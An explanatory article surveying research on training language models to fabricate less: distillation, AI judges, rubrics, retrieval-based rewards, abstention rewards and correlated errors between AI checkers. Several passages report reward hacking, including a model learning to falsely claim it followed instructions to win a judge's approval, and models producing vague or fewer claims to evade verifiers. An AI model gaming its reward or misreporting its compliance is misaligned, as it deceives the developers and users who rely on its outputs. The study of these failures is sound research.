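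The second stage replaces human comparisons with a model's. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and another model uses a principle to choose the less harmful one. In the basic version, the second model's probabilities become the label, so a 70% preference for the first answer counts for less than a 95% preference. A reward model learns from these labels, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF. Crowd-workers judged the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human labels of harm. With too much training, though, the model over-optimised and started adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

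People still did much of the work. They wrote the principles, the sample critiques that showed the model what to do, and 42,496 of the 182,831 provoking requests. They also supplied all 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and the model that wrote the first drafts had learned from human feedback.

Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the constitution's list of separate principles with a long document that also explains the reasons for them. According to the company, Claude uses this document to generate training data, including conversations in which the document is relevant, answers that follow it and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic asks Claude in the document to acknowledge uncertainty, but Claude can't learn from it which of its own claims are false.

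### Stronger models as teachers

In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) produces training material for a weaker one (the student). The simplest method is to send the teacher a large set of requests, discard its poor answers and fine-tune the student on the rest.

The term originally had a narrower meaning, which is now coming back into use. Instead of copying only the teacher's words, the student learns to match its probabilities for every possible next fragment of text. In newer versions, the student writes the answer and the teacher's probabilities serve as a grade for each fragment:

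score = log P_teacher − log P_student

Suppose the student gives an invented date a 20% probability and the teacher gives it 1%. The score is log(0.01/0.20), or about −3, so training makes the date less likely. The student gets feedback on its own mistakes, which it would not get by copying finished answers. Lambert lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models that use methods like this.

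In Lambert's expert judgement, which is not based on a count, model-written answers have largely replaced human ones for supervised fine-tuning, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Laboratories often train a large model partly to produce training examples for their smaller ones, and developers of open models commonly use answers from closed models. The collections of examples have also grown. Alpaca, from 2023, has 52,000 requests and about ten million fragments of text, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has over a million examples and about ten billion fragments. Lambert thinks the shift away from human data is less clear for comparisons between answers, because leading laboratories still regard human preferences as a competitive advantage.

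### How a correct answer could teach guessing

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that even correct examples can teach a model to fabricate. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported his example, a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, to which the right answer is "Solo". If the film appeared in the pretraining data, the model learns to state a fact it already has. If it didn't, the model learns to give an answer it has no basis for. Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) had made a similar point: a model becomes overconfident if the person who writes its examples knows more than it does, and underconfident if that person knows less.

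Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explains how training examples can teach a model to invent answers. If the answer in an example is the name of a film, and the model doesn't already know that answer, it could memorise the name, which would do no harm but wouldn't help with other questions. Developers want the model to learn something general, and the general lesson of many such examples is to produce a plausible name. People who write examples can't avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has. Reinforcement learning should discourage invented answers, as long as the scorer can recognise them.

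Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, has the same problem. The teacher's answers include facts that the student lacks, which encourages the student to guess, and the teacher may also abstain from questions the student could answer, which encourages the student to abstain too. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would fabricate more often.

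Goldberg's argument concerns questions that the model has to answer from memory. A reader of the post cited InstructGPT's lower fabrication rate before training on ratings, but that figure came from tasks where the request supplies the facts. Other readers raised a better objection, asking why an example wouldn't teach the model the fact, as pretraining does. Answering that requires an experiment.

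### What happens when a model learns new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with PaLM 2-S, a Google model. To find out which facts the base model had already learned, they collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts. If none was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of questions and answers, varying the share of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

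The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best point, usually after five to ten passes through the examples, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and leaving them out made almost no difference. After fifty passes it had learned them all but had lost some of the facts it already had.

| Accuracy on test questions (%) | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, fifty passes | Facts the base model always got right, best stopping point | Facts the base model always got right, fifty passes |
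|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on facts it always got right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Trained on facts it sometimes got right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Trained on unknown facts | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The harm spread to other kinds of question, so training the model on the locations of unfamiliar places could make it worse at answering questions about who founded an organisation. The best examples were about facts that the model sometimes got right, which suggests that developers shouldn't remove every example that the model can't reliably answer.

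Changing the answers to unknown questions to "I don't know" greatly reduced the number of wrong answers. When half the training examples were unknown, the ordinary model answered every test question and got 43.0% right at the best stopping point, or 57 wrong answers per hundred questions. The model trained to abstain answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, or about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones per hundred questions.

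The experiment used one model and short factual answers, and few developers would make fifty passes through their examples. The results also don't quite fit Schulman's explanation. A habit of guessing should show up on questions the model can't answer, but here the model lost facts it had reliably given before.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for another cause. They repeated the experiment on open models, and accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new ones, but stayed stable when all the training examples were about known facts. They then taught a model invented facts, some about realistic names, such as the claim that "Bergadena" is in Greece, and others about codes such as "Loc_fcfb42". With realistic names, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as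 Milan, and it lost more old facts as it learned more new ones. With codes, it lost almost none, even after a million new facts. The form of the name should not have mattered if learning to answer unknown questions did the damage.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar ones already stored in the model. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding, that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts. Interference explains the lost facts better than a habit of guessing does, but both effects could well be real. Kaplan and colleagues counted only wrong answers to questions the model had previously got right, so they did not measure whether it guessed more on questions it could never answer, which was Schulman's concern. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Katie Kang and others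 that gives him some support. In that study, fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples from their training.

As a remedy, Kaplan and colleagues propose a kind of distillation in which the model is its own teacher. They trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then trained the original on the new facts while penalising it for moving away from the copy's probabilities. It learned nearly as many new facts as before and lost only about 2 points on the old ones.

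They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, whose answers came from an OpenAI model. This is close to the case Schulman warned about. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run, but ended only 2.6 points below the model's starting level. With self-distillation, it ended 3.1 points above the starting level. So in this test, the student lost some of its facts by imitating a stronger model, but not many.

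### Should a model learn from its own answers?

If training on unfamiliar facts leads a model to make things up, its own answers might be safer examples than better-informed ones. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *FLAME* with biographies written by Meta's Llama-2 7B, scoring each by the percentage of its facts that were correct. The model scored 39.1% from memory and 55.4% when it could consult retrieved documents. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each kind of biography and tested both copies without documents. The copy trained on the more accurate biographies scored 35.7%, and the copy trained on those written from memory scored 37.9%.

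That gap is small, but it became large with preference training. Training the model to prefer the well-sourced biographies over its own lowered the score to 23.5%. Using outside evidence to pick better and worse answers from among the model's own biographies, according to how many facts were correct, raised the score to 41.6%.

The full method, FLAME, first uses a model to classify whether a request needs a factual answer. Training then uses the model's own answers for requests that do and human-written answers for the rest. With the larger Llama-2 70B, this supervised step raised the score on biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. Errors per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, while correct facts fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. The score rose by 2.8 points on one of two other sets of factual requests and didn't improve on the other. The base model had scored 53.1% on biographies when shown five samples,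 so FLAME recovered only part of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) did not reproduce even that gain. It applied FLAME's supervised step to Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, and the model did slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning on human answers. One likely reason is that a model's own answers contain its factual errors, and training on those answers can reinforce them.

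Becker and colleagues propose keeping the human answers and removing whatever the base model can't recall. In their method, Recall Rewrite, GPT-5 mini splits each answer into claims and writes five questions about each factual one. The base model answers every question twice. A claim passes if at least two of the questions produce a supporting answer and no more than two produce a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the answer without the claims that failed, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left. About 79% of the factual claims passed.

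They compared this with an earlier filter, which removes claims that the base model rates as unlikely. Each trained model then wrote biographies of 500 people.

| Training examples | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0 |
| Human answers, improbable claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1 |
| Human answers after Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2 |

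These figures imply about 9,000 unsupported claims after training on unedited human answers and about 2,000 after Recall Rewrite. But the Recall Rewrite model refused half the requests and made only half as many supported claims. Almost all its refusals were about people about whom the ordinary model had made up claims. The simpler filter cut unsupported claims by about a third and lost hardly any supported ones, so it may be the better choice where refusals are a serious problem.

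### A weak teacher can flatter the judge

AI systems can also judge answers instead of writing them, but developers may have overestimated how much the judging helps. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Archit Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examines a common way to train open models. The model first learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then learned from comparisons made by GPT-4, a much stronger model. The second step brought large gains, but nobody had established whether they came from the feedback or from using a stronger model.

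The researchers used the same requests, about 46,000, for both approaches. In the usual recipe, the student imitated GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of them and learned from GPT-4's comparisons on the rest. In the alternative, it imitated GPT-4's answers to all of them and received no comparisons. The researchers then measured each student's win rate by having GPT-4 compare the student's answers to 805 new requests with those of an older OpenAI model.

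Training on GPT-4's comparisons often raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4 without the comparisons did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the examples and made the comparisons, the comparisons added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when an early version of Claude replaced GPT-4.

For one student, Mistral 7B, training on comparisons added 14.4 points with direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a separate reward model. With ordinary reinforcement learning, comparisons added at most 3.4 points, perhaps because the researchers had little computing power for it. The researchers report an advantage of about 20 points for GPT-4's answers, but don't make clear whether this is the gain over GPT-3.5's answers or the lead over reinforcement learning.

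Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simulation with 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitation takes the student close to the teacher's level. With feedback, a judge can only favour the better of the answers it is given, so if the student hardly ever writes a very good answer, the judge can rarely reward one. Feedback could still take a student past its teacher if some of the student's answers were already better than the teacher's.

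The study measured GPT-4's preferences among the answers, not whether the answers were true. A student model that copied GPT-4's style and made up the details could have scored well. The result also may not apply to human feedback, because people find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one.

### What students inherit

AI systems can do most of the writing, and a strong model's answers are often more thorough than what a hired writer has time for. The examples show a student model how to structure an explanation or follow an instruction. But all students trained on the same teacher model's examples learn from the same false statements. They can also pick up less visible traits from the teacher. Repeated training on model-written text can reduce accuracy and variety, although Lambert considers this largely avoidable with good filters, several teachers and some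 human data.

A teacher model's caution is harder to pass on than its style. If the teacher learned a chemist's birthday from its training data, its best answer is the date, but the best example for a student model whose training data lacked the date would be "I don't know". Examples therefore have to fit the particular student, whether a person or an AI system writes them, and finding out what the student can recall takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to classify their questions for a single base model.

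Examples can fit the model perfectly and still be false. If a human writer and the base model share a misconception, it passes Recall Rewrite's test because the model recalls it consistently. Becker and colleagues also checked the base model's own answers against Wikipedia and fine-tuned only on the claims Wikipedia supported. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 34.0% with FLAME's unchecked answers to 42.3%, but the number of supported claims fell from 5,066 to 3,663.

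## Can AI systems judge answers and check facts in place of people?

Many developers have AI systems do some of the judging that people do in RLHF, as Anthropic did for harmlessness in Constitutional AI. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) can extend this to helpfulness or any other quality that people rate. It is less clear that an AI judge can stop a model from making things up, because the judge can pick the better-sounding answer without knowing which one is true.

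### How an AI judge labels a pair of answers

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI and human feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024). They used the company's PaLM 2 models both as the judge and as the model in training. One task was summarising Reddit posts.

The judge's prompt began with instructions like those that human raters receive, which defined a good summary by its coherence, accuracy and coverage. The post and two summaries, numbered 1 and 2, came next, followed by a request to explain which summary was better. The researchers added the judge's explanation and the words "Preferred Summary=" to the prompt, then recorded the probabilities that the judge gave to "1" and "2" as the next piece of text. If these were 0.6 and 0.4, the label was a 60% preference for the first summary.

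The order of the summaries affected which one the judge chose. When Lee and colleagues swapped them, the largest judge picked the same position, and therefore the other summary, in 18% of pairs. The smallest judge did so in 56%. They therefore ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge gives a summary an 80% chance of being the better one when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label is 65%. A reward model then learns to predict these labels, as in Constitutional AI.

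With the best prompts, the largest judge agreed with human raters on 78% of the summaries, 69% of the comparisons for helpfulness and 72% of those for harmlessness. People agree with one another on 73% to 77% of such summaries, but the judge was tested only on pairs about which the human rater was very confident, and those are probably easier. Asking the judge for an explanation usually raised agreement by one or two percentage points, although the explanations were not always true. In one, the judge rejected a summary for claiming that a girlfriend had graduated from college, when the summary had mentioned her "lack of college graduation".

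Direct RLAIF removes the reward model, whose scores become less reliable as training produces answers unlike those it learned from. The judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the score is an average weighted by the probability of each rating:

score = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

If the judge gives a 20% probability to a 6, 50% to a 7 and 30% to an 8, the score is 7.1. The drawback is that the judge has to score every answer during training, whereas ordinary RLAIF uses the judge only once, to label the comparisons.

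### AI feedback against human feedback

People judged the models without knowing which was which. They preferred the summaries of the model trained on AI feedback to those of its starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human feedback. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. When people compared the two trained models directly, they preferred each about half the time. AI feedback did better on harmlessness, where people judged 88% of the answers harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for the starting model.

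Length accounted for some of the improvement in the summaries. After adjustment for length, the win rates over the starting model fell to 59% and 61%, still almost equal. Lee and colleagues estimated that a label cost $0.06 from an AI judge and $0.67 from a person, at 2023 prices and excluding the expense of training raters.

The judge in these comparisons was much larger than the model it trained. Archit Sharma and colleagues found that improvements credited to a strong judge can be ones that a strong teacher's answers would have brought anyway. That can't fully explain these results, because a judge the same size as the student also worked, with a win rate of 68% on summaries. In helpful conversation, the judge for direct RLAIF was the model that training started from, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time, so a model can evidently recognise a good answer more reliably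 than it writes one.

All these figures measure what people liked, and nobody checked the facts in the helpful conversations. Checking a summary against the post requires careful reading rather than knowledge of the world. The researchers noticed that models trained on human feedback sometimes invented details, such as the age of the person who wrote the post, where models trained on AI feedback did not. They then had people rank 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence and found no significant difference, though so few examples could have revealed only a large one.

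In another example from the paper, by contrast, the model trained on human feedback was more accurate. Someone wrote in a post that they had bought a computer for 5,000 kr and a monitor for about 2,000 kr. The model trained on human feedback got both prices right, while the one trained on AI feedback wrote that the computer cost 7,000 kr.

### Judges with written criteria

PaLM 2 is now several generations old, and newer judges often receive more guidance, such as a rubric. This is a list of criteria for answering one particular request, and it may cover factual correctness, tone and presentation. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes the rubric and another reasons about two answers before choosing between them. Training rewards both models when the choice matches a recorded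 preference.

DeepSeek uses rubrics to train its own products. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), simple rules and test cases still score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the model being trained acts as the judge in place of a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. The report states that this requires "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", which could mean dozens or thousands of labels.

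Other designs still rely on human preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for long research reports. The model earns reward for correct formatting, for rubrics that an AI judge rates highly, and for rubrics that rank the report people preferred above the one they rejected. Only the last reward comes directly from people's comparisons.

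Many rubric writers learn by comparing a good answer with a bad one and listing the differences. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, point out that this can miss requirements that both answers meet or both violate. If both answers invent their sources, comparing them gives no reason to add a rule against invented sources. Liu and Wang's system, ReVeR, therefore writes the rubric from the request alone.

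ReVeR's rubrics have hard rules, which an answer either meets or doesn't, and principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. The total is

score = number of hard rules met + (average score on the principles) / 101

An answer that meets three rules and averages 90 on the principles scores 3.89, while one that meets four rules and averages 20 scores 4.20. Each rule met adds 1 point and the principles together always add less than 1, so good style can never make up for a broken rule.

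The judge can also write and run short programs, so it can count the words in an answer instead of estimating. To train ReVeR, Liu and Wang had a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write rubrics and judgements without seeing which answer a rater had preferred. They used the recorded preferences only afterwards, to filter the pairs, and kept 30,310 of 41,388. In most of the discarded pairs, the model's scores favoured the answer the rater had not preferred.

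These results suggest that a judge should not be measured only by how well it predicts people's preferences. Further training made ReVeR's rubrics better at predicting preferences but less similar to rubrics written by experts. Among the rival judges, the one that predicted preferences most accurately worked poorly for training. It rewarded a model for falsely claiming that its answers complied with the instructions, and the model learned to make that claim while following instructions less well than before.

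### Judging from memory

A program can count the words in an answer, but it can't establish whether a Danish trial of sleeping pills took place in 2019. A rubric that requires factual correctness doesn't solve this, because the judge still has to find out what is correct.

Suppose a model writes two biographies of an obscure chemist, one giving the birthday as 3 July and the other as 15 June. A judge that has never come across the date can only compare the writing, so its labels contain no information about the birthday, however many it gives. A larger judge that learned the date in pretraining can pick the right biography, and so can a small judge that is given the chemist's entry in a reliable encyclopedia.

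An AI judge that uses outside evidence adds information to training. Without that evidence, it can add only what it learned in its own training, which may still be useful if it learned more than the model being trained. If both models learned from much the same text, the judge has less to add and may well rate the same falsehoods as true.

### Searching for contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, built outside evidence into the reward. They started with requests that people had sent to chatbots and kept those whose answers contained checkable facts. For each request, they searched the web in advance, using an existing answer as the query, and stored up to ten pages. They dropped requests with fewer than three pages.

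During training, the model writes several answers to a request. For each answer, a search program selects the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages. A second model, Qwen3-32B, then reads the request, the answer and the passages and looks for contradictions. The answer earns a reward of 1 if the second model finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any, however many true statements the answer contains.

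"I don't know" also earns 1, because no document contradicts it. The reward alone therefore doesn't favor a right answer over an abstention. The model keeps answering because training also penalizes it for drifting away from the starting model, and under that penalty all answers that earn 1 gain probability in the same proportion. If the model starts out right on a question 60% of the time, abstains 5% of the time and is wrong otherwise, removing all the wrong answers would leave it right 92% of the time and abstaining 8%. On a question it never gets right, it would always abstain. When the researchers set the penalty too low, the model learned to earn the reward with very short, uninformative answers.

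Chen and colleagues tried several rewards on Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had already completed its ordinary training.

| Reward | False claims in long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | Average on ten tests of other skills | Score on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 61.6 | 54.7 |
| AI judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 55.0 |
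| Share of claims that documents support | 40.6 | 42.3 | 59.6 | 42.2 |
| 1 or 0 for contradictions | 37.5 | 27.6 | 62.2 | 53.9 |

The ten tests cover knowledge, reasoning, programming and following instructions. One of them, AlpacaEval, uses an AI judge to compare answers to open-ended requests. The model rewarded for the share of supported claims did badly on it because it had learned to write vague, trivially true statements or true facts that had little to do with the request. The 1-or-0 reward gives no partial credit for such statements. The model trained with it also did well on other skills partly because the researchers stopped training when the score on any test fell by more than a tenth.

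The model became more selective about what it claimed. Before training, its biographies contained 30 claims on average, of which 8.8 were correct; afterwards they contained 13.6, of which 8.6 were correct. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it abstained 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so the documents taught it which claims to leave out but almost no new facts.

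The judge in the second row of the table had no documents, but it was also rating overall quality rather than truth, so the row doesn't prove that a judge without documents makes fabrication worse. In one example, correcting a factual error raised this judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. A fairer test would have the same judge rate only truth, once with documents and once without. The researchers found that evidence alone is not enough. When they had the verifier read the documents and rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10, the model learned to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles.

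The reward also doesn't penalize an invented fact that no stored page contradicts. If no page mentions the chemist's birthday, a made-up date earns 1. For the final tests, the researchers used a stricter standard and counted a claim in a long answer as false unless documents supported it. The reduction in false claims holds by this standard, although an AI system, GPT-4.1 mini, again applied it.

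### Hiding the answer from the checker

A checker that has just read a fluent answer may look for reasons to accept it. To avoid this, *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not show the checker the answer being tested. The method is for tasks in which a language model has to answer from documents it has been given.

One model plays three roles. Suppose the documents describe a drug trial with 412 patients. In its first role, the model writes an answer that says there were 421. In its second role, it turns this answer into a question, "How many patients took part in the trial?", with 421 as the recorded reply. In its third role, it receives the question and the documents, but not the answer or the recorded reply. It attempts the question several times and takes the most common result, 412. The two numbers don't match, so the reward is −1. An answer gets the highest reward, 0, only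 if all its numbers match.

Training needed only questions and documents, with no answer key. One version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, learned from 4,721 biomedical questions and another from 9,000 general ones. Averaged over four tests, the share of responses that agreed with the documents rose from 55.2% to about 75% for both versions. On another test, FACTS Grounding, it rose from 57.1% to 85.2% for the biomedical version and to 80.1% for the general one. Applying the full penalty for any mismatch worked better than scaling the penalty to the share of mismatches.

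These are large improvements, but the researchers chose which stage of training to report by its average score on the test benchmarks themselves, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. They also did not compare their checker with one that could see the answer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from hiding the answer and how much from training the model to match its documents.

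Li and colleagues limited the questions to numbers, so an invented name or cause could not directly reduce the model's reward. The model also learned to write answers that gave rise to fewer questions, which left fewer chances of a mismatch. The number of questions fell steadily during training until the researchers required at least three per answer. The checker tests only whether an answer matches the documents, so if they contain a wrong figure, the model is rewarded for repeating it.

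### A model that questions itself

Some methods use no documents when the model is in use. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) used a method called VeriFY to train models to test their own answers for consistency. In one example, the model is asked who was president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared, and it answers Dwight Eisenhower. It then generates a related question, which American leader held office in the year the strip first appeared, and answers Harry Truman. It returns to the original question, now answers Truman, detects that its two answers conflict, and tells the user that it doesn't know.

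Truman was correct, so the model withheld a right answer it had just worked out. VeriFY uses the second answer only to decide whether to trust the first. This is an easier task than the self-correction Huang and colleagues tested, where the model had to replace a wrong answer with a right one.

The training examples came from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with known answers. Each model wrote its own answers, while a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the follow-up questions and judged whether the answers agreed. The examples contained false statements like the one about Eisenhower. In the two most successful versions, training skipped these passages, so that the model learned to check an answer without learning the error.

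Altinisik and colleagues report that VeriFY reduced fabrication by 9.7% to 53.3%, depending on the model and test, while lowering recall (here, the share of known answers that the model still gives) by 0.4% to 5.7%. Some reductions in their detailed results are larger. Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, went from 22.0 wrong answers per hundred quiz questions to 10.0, while its right answers fell only from 77.0 to 74.7. A cruder method, which trains the model to say "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong, reduced wrong answers further, to 6.9, but left only 64.3 right ones.

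This judge does well from memory because a model's memory contains more than its first answer shows, including signs of doubt that a second question can bring out. But its training relied on outside evidence, because the researchers used the known answers to select the examples. They kept those in which the model was right and consistent or wrong and inconsistent, and discarded every case in which it gave the same wrong answer both times.

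Those discarded cases are the ones consistency checks can't catch. If a model has firmly learned a wrong birthday, it will give the same date however the question is phrased. Detectors based on disagreement between answers failed for the same reason on Hu and colleagues' pairs of scientists.

A model's uncertainty also seems to be largely specific to that model. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples that Gemma-2-9B generated, it abstained on only 0.3% of questions. Examples from a smaller Qwen model worked much better. A developer therefore can't simply use self-checking examples from another company's model.

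### What should "I don't know" be worth?

The most direct way to encourage abstention is to reward it. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount, r, for "I don't know". An answer that has probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 points on average, so the model should answer only when p is greater than (1 + r)/2. This scoring adds to training the kind of confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks.

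The researchers took four-option questions from medical entrance exams and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. They graded the answers with an answer key, so they didn't need an AI judge. They trained two small models, Qwen-3-4B and IBM's Granite-3.3-2B.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Granite: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
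| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

In the first row, neither model abstained, as the formula predicts, since even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. In the last row, Granite stopped answering altogether. This may have been its best strategy, though it looks like a failure of training. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right. If it can't distinguish those questions from the rest, answering every question scores an average of 0.468 − 0.532, or about −0.06 points, while abstaining every time scores 0.3.

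Qwen started at 67.5% right, so answering every question would have scored 0.35 points. The mix of answering and abstaining it learned scored about 0.50, which required some ability to tell which questions it would get right. Rewarding abstention can only make use of an ability the model already has, and a model with little of it stops answering. The tests had only about 100 questions, though, so differences of a few points between rows may be chance.

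Reinforcement learning also can't reward something a model never does. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite initially almost never answered "I don't know", and it didn't learn to with r at −0.25. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on examples after replacing a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After further reinforcement learning with r at −0.5, it abstained on 39% of the problems. Its wrong answers fell from 50.4% to 26%, but its right answers also fell, from 49.6% to 35%.

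The number of right answers lost to caution varied widely between these methods. With the highest reward for abstaining, Qwen-3-4B gave 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred exam questions than the untrained model with the same five options, but also 17 fewer right ones. With VeriFY, Gemma-2-9B gave 12 fewer wrong answers and about 2 fewer right ones. On PopQA, with the reward for uncontradicted answers, Qwen3-8B gave 44 fewer wrong answers and about 2 fewer right ones. But Qwen3-8B had only about 20 right answers per hundred to lose, and all three models took different tests, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods. MARCH's results aren't comparable with these because they measure agreement with documents.

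The methods also differ in how widely a developer could apply them. Answer keys exist only for questions that somebody has already answered in a form a program can grade, such as exam and quiz questions. A search can cover almost any request on a subject people have published about, but the results still have to be read, and in these experiments another language model read them.

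## When does an AI judge miss the errors of the model it checks?

When one language model accepts another's answer, either the answer is right or both models have made the same mistake, and the verdict looks the same in both cases. Developers who use AI judges therefore assume that the judge and the model it checks go wrong on different questions, but they seldom test this.

### How often two checkers accept the same falsehood

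Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term "false agreement" for the case in which two models both accept the same false claim. How often it happens depends on how accurate each model is and how far their errors overlap:

FA = p1 · p2 + ρ · √(p1(1 − p1)) · √(p2(1 − p2))

FA is the share of false claims that both models accept, and p1 and p2 are the shares that each accepts. ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one model's mistakes give no information about the other's, and it rises as more of their mistakes fall on the same claims. The first term, p1 · p2, is the overlap expected by chance alone. The two square roots are the standard deviations of the models' errors, and multiplying them by ρ gives the additional share of false claims that both accept.

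Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and a better one accepts 5%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the better checker accepts 50. If their errors are independent, the weaker checker accepts a tenth of those 50, so both accept 5 claims, or 0.5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, multiplying that by the standard deviations of the two checkers' errors (0.36 × 0.3 × 0.218) adds about 2.4 percentage points, and both accept about 2.9% of false claims. That share can't exceed 5%, because the better checker accepts only 5%.

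The weaker checker exposes one of the better checker's errors whenever it disagrees, so the share it exposes is 1 − FA/min(p1, p2).

| Correlation between the errors | False claims that both accept (%) | Better checker's errors that the other exposes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5 | 90 |
| 0.26 | 2.2 | 56 |
| 0.36 | 2.9 | 43 |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5.0 | 0 |

The error rates are the same in every row, so a developer who knows only how accurate two models are can't tell whether one is a useful check on the other. A low correlation doesn't guarantee a useful check either. If a developer replaced the weaker checker with one that had a correlation of only 0.26 but accepted 20% of false claims, false agreement would rise from 2.9% to 3.3%.

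### Models from different companies

A common precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family, meaning a group of related models from one developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this precaution by having 15 open models from five families judge whether claims from five collections were true. The claims ranged from comparisons of numbers to common misconceptions. The researchers took each model's verdicts from its text output and from probes, simple classifiers trained to separate true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity.

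In the comparison between families, which used the probes, errors were less correlated across families than within them, but the rate of false agreement was similar. With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, while false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, while false agreement was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

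False agreement changed little because about half of it came from the formula's first term, which depends only on accuracy. The drop in correlation therefore reduced it by roughly one percentage point. Some of the models that appeared only in mixed pairs were also less accurate than average, which offset part of the benefit. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models matters a great deal, but the developer's name is a poor guide for choosing them.

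The researchers adjusted the text verdicts to accept as many claims as the probes did. After this adjustment, using the probes instead of the text output lowered false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of this gain came from better accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text verdicts.

Studies of many more models also find that errors overlap across companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a larger collection, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar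 errors. Even after allowing for that, more accurate models shared more of their errors.

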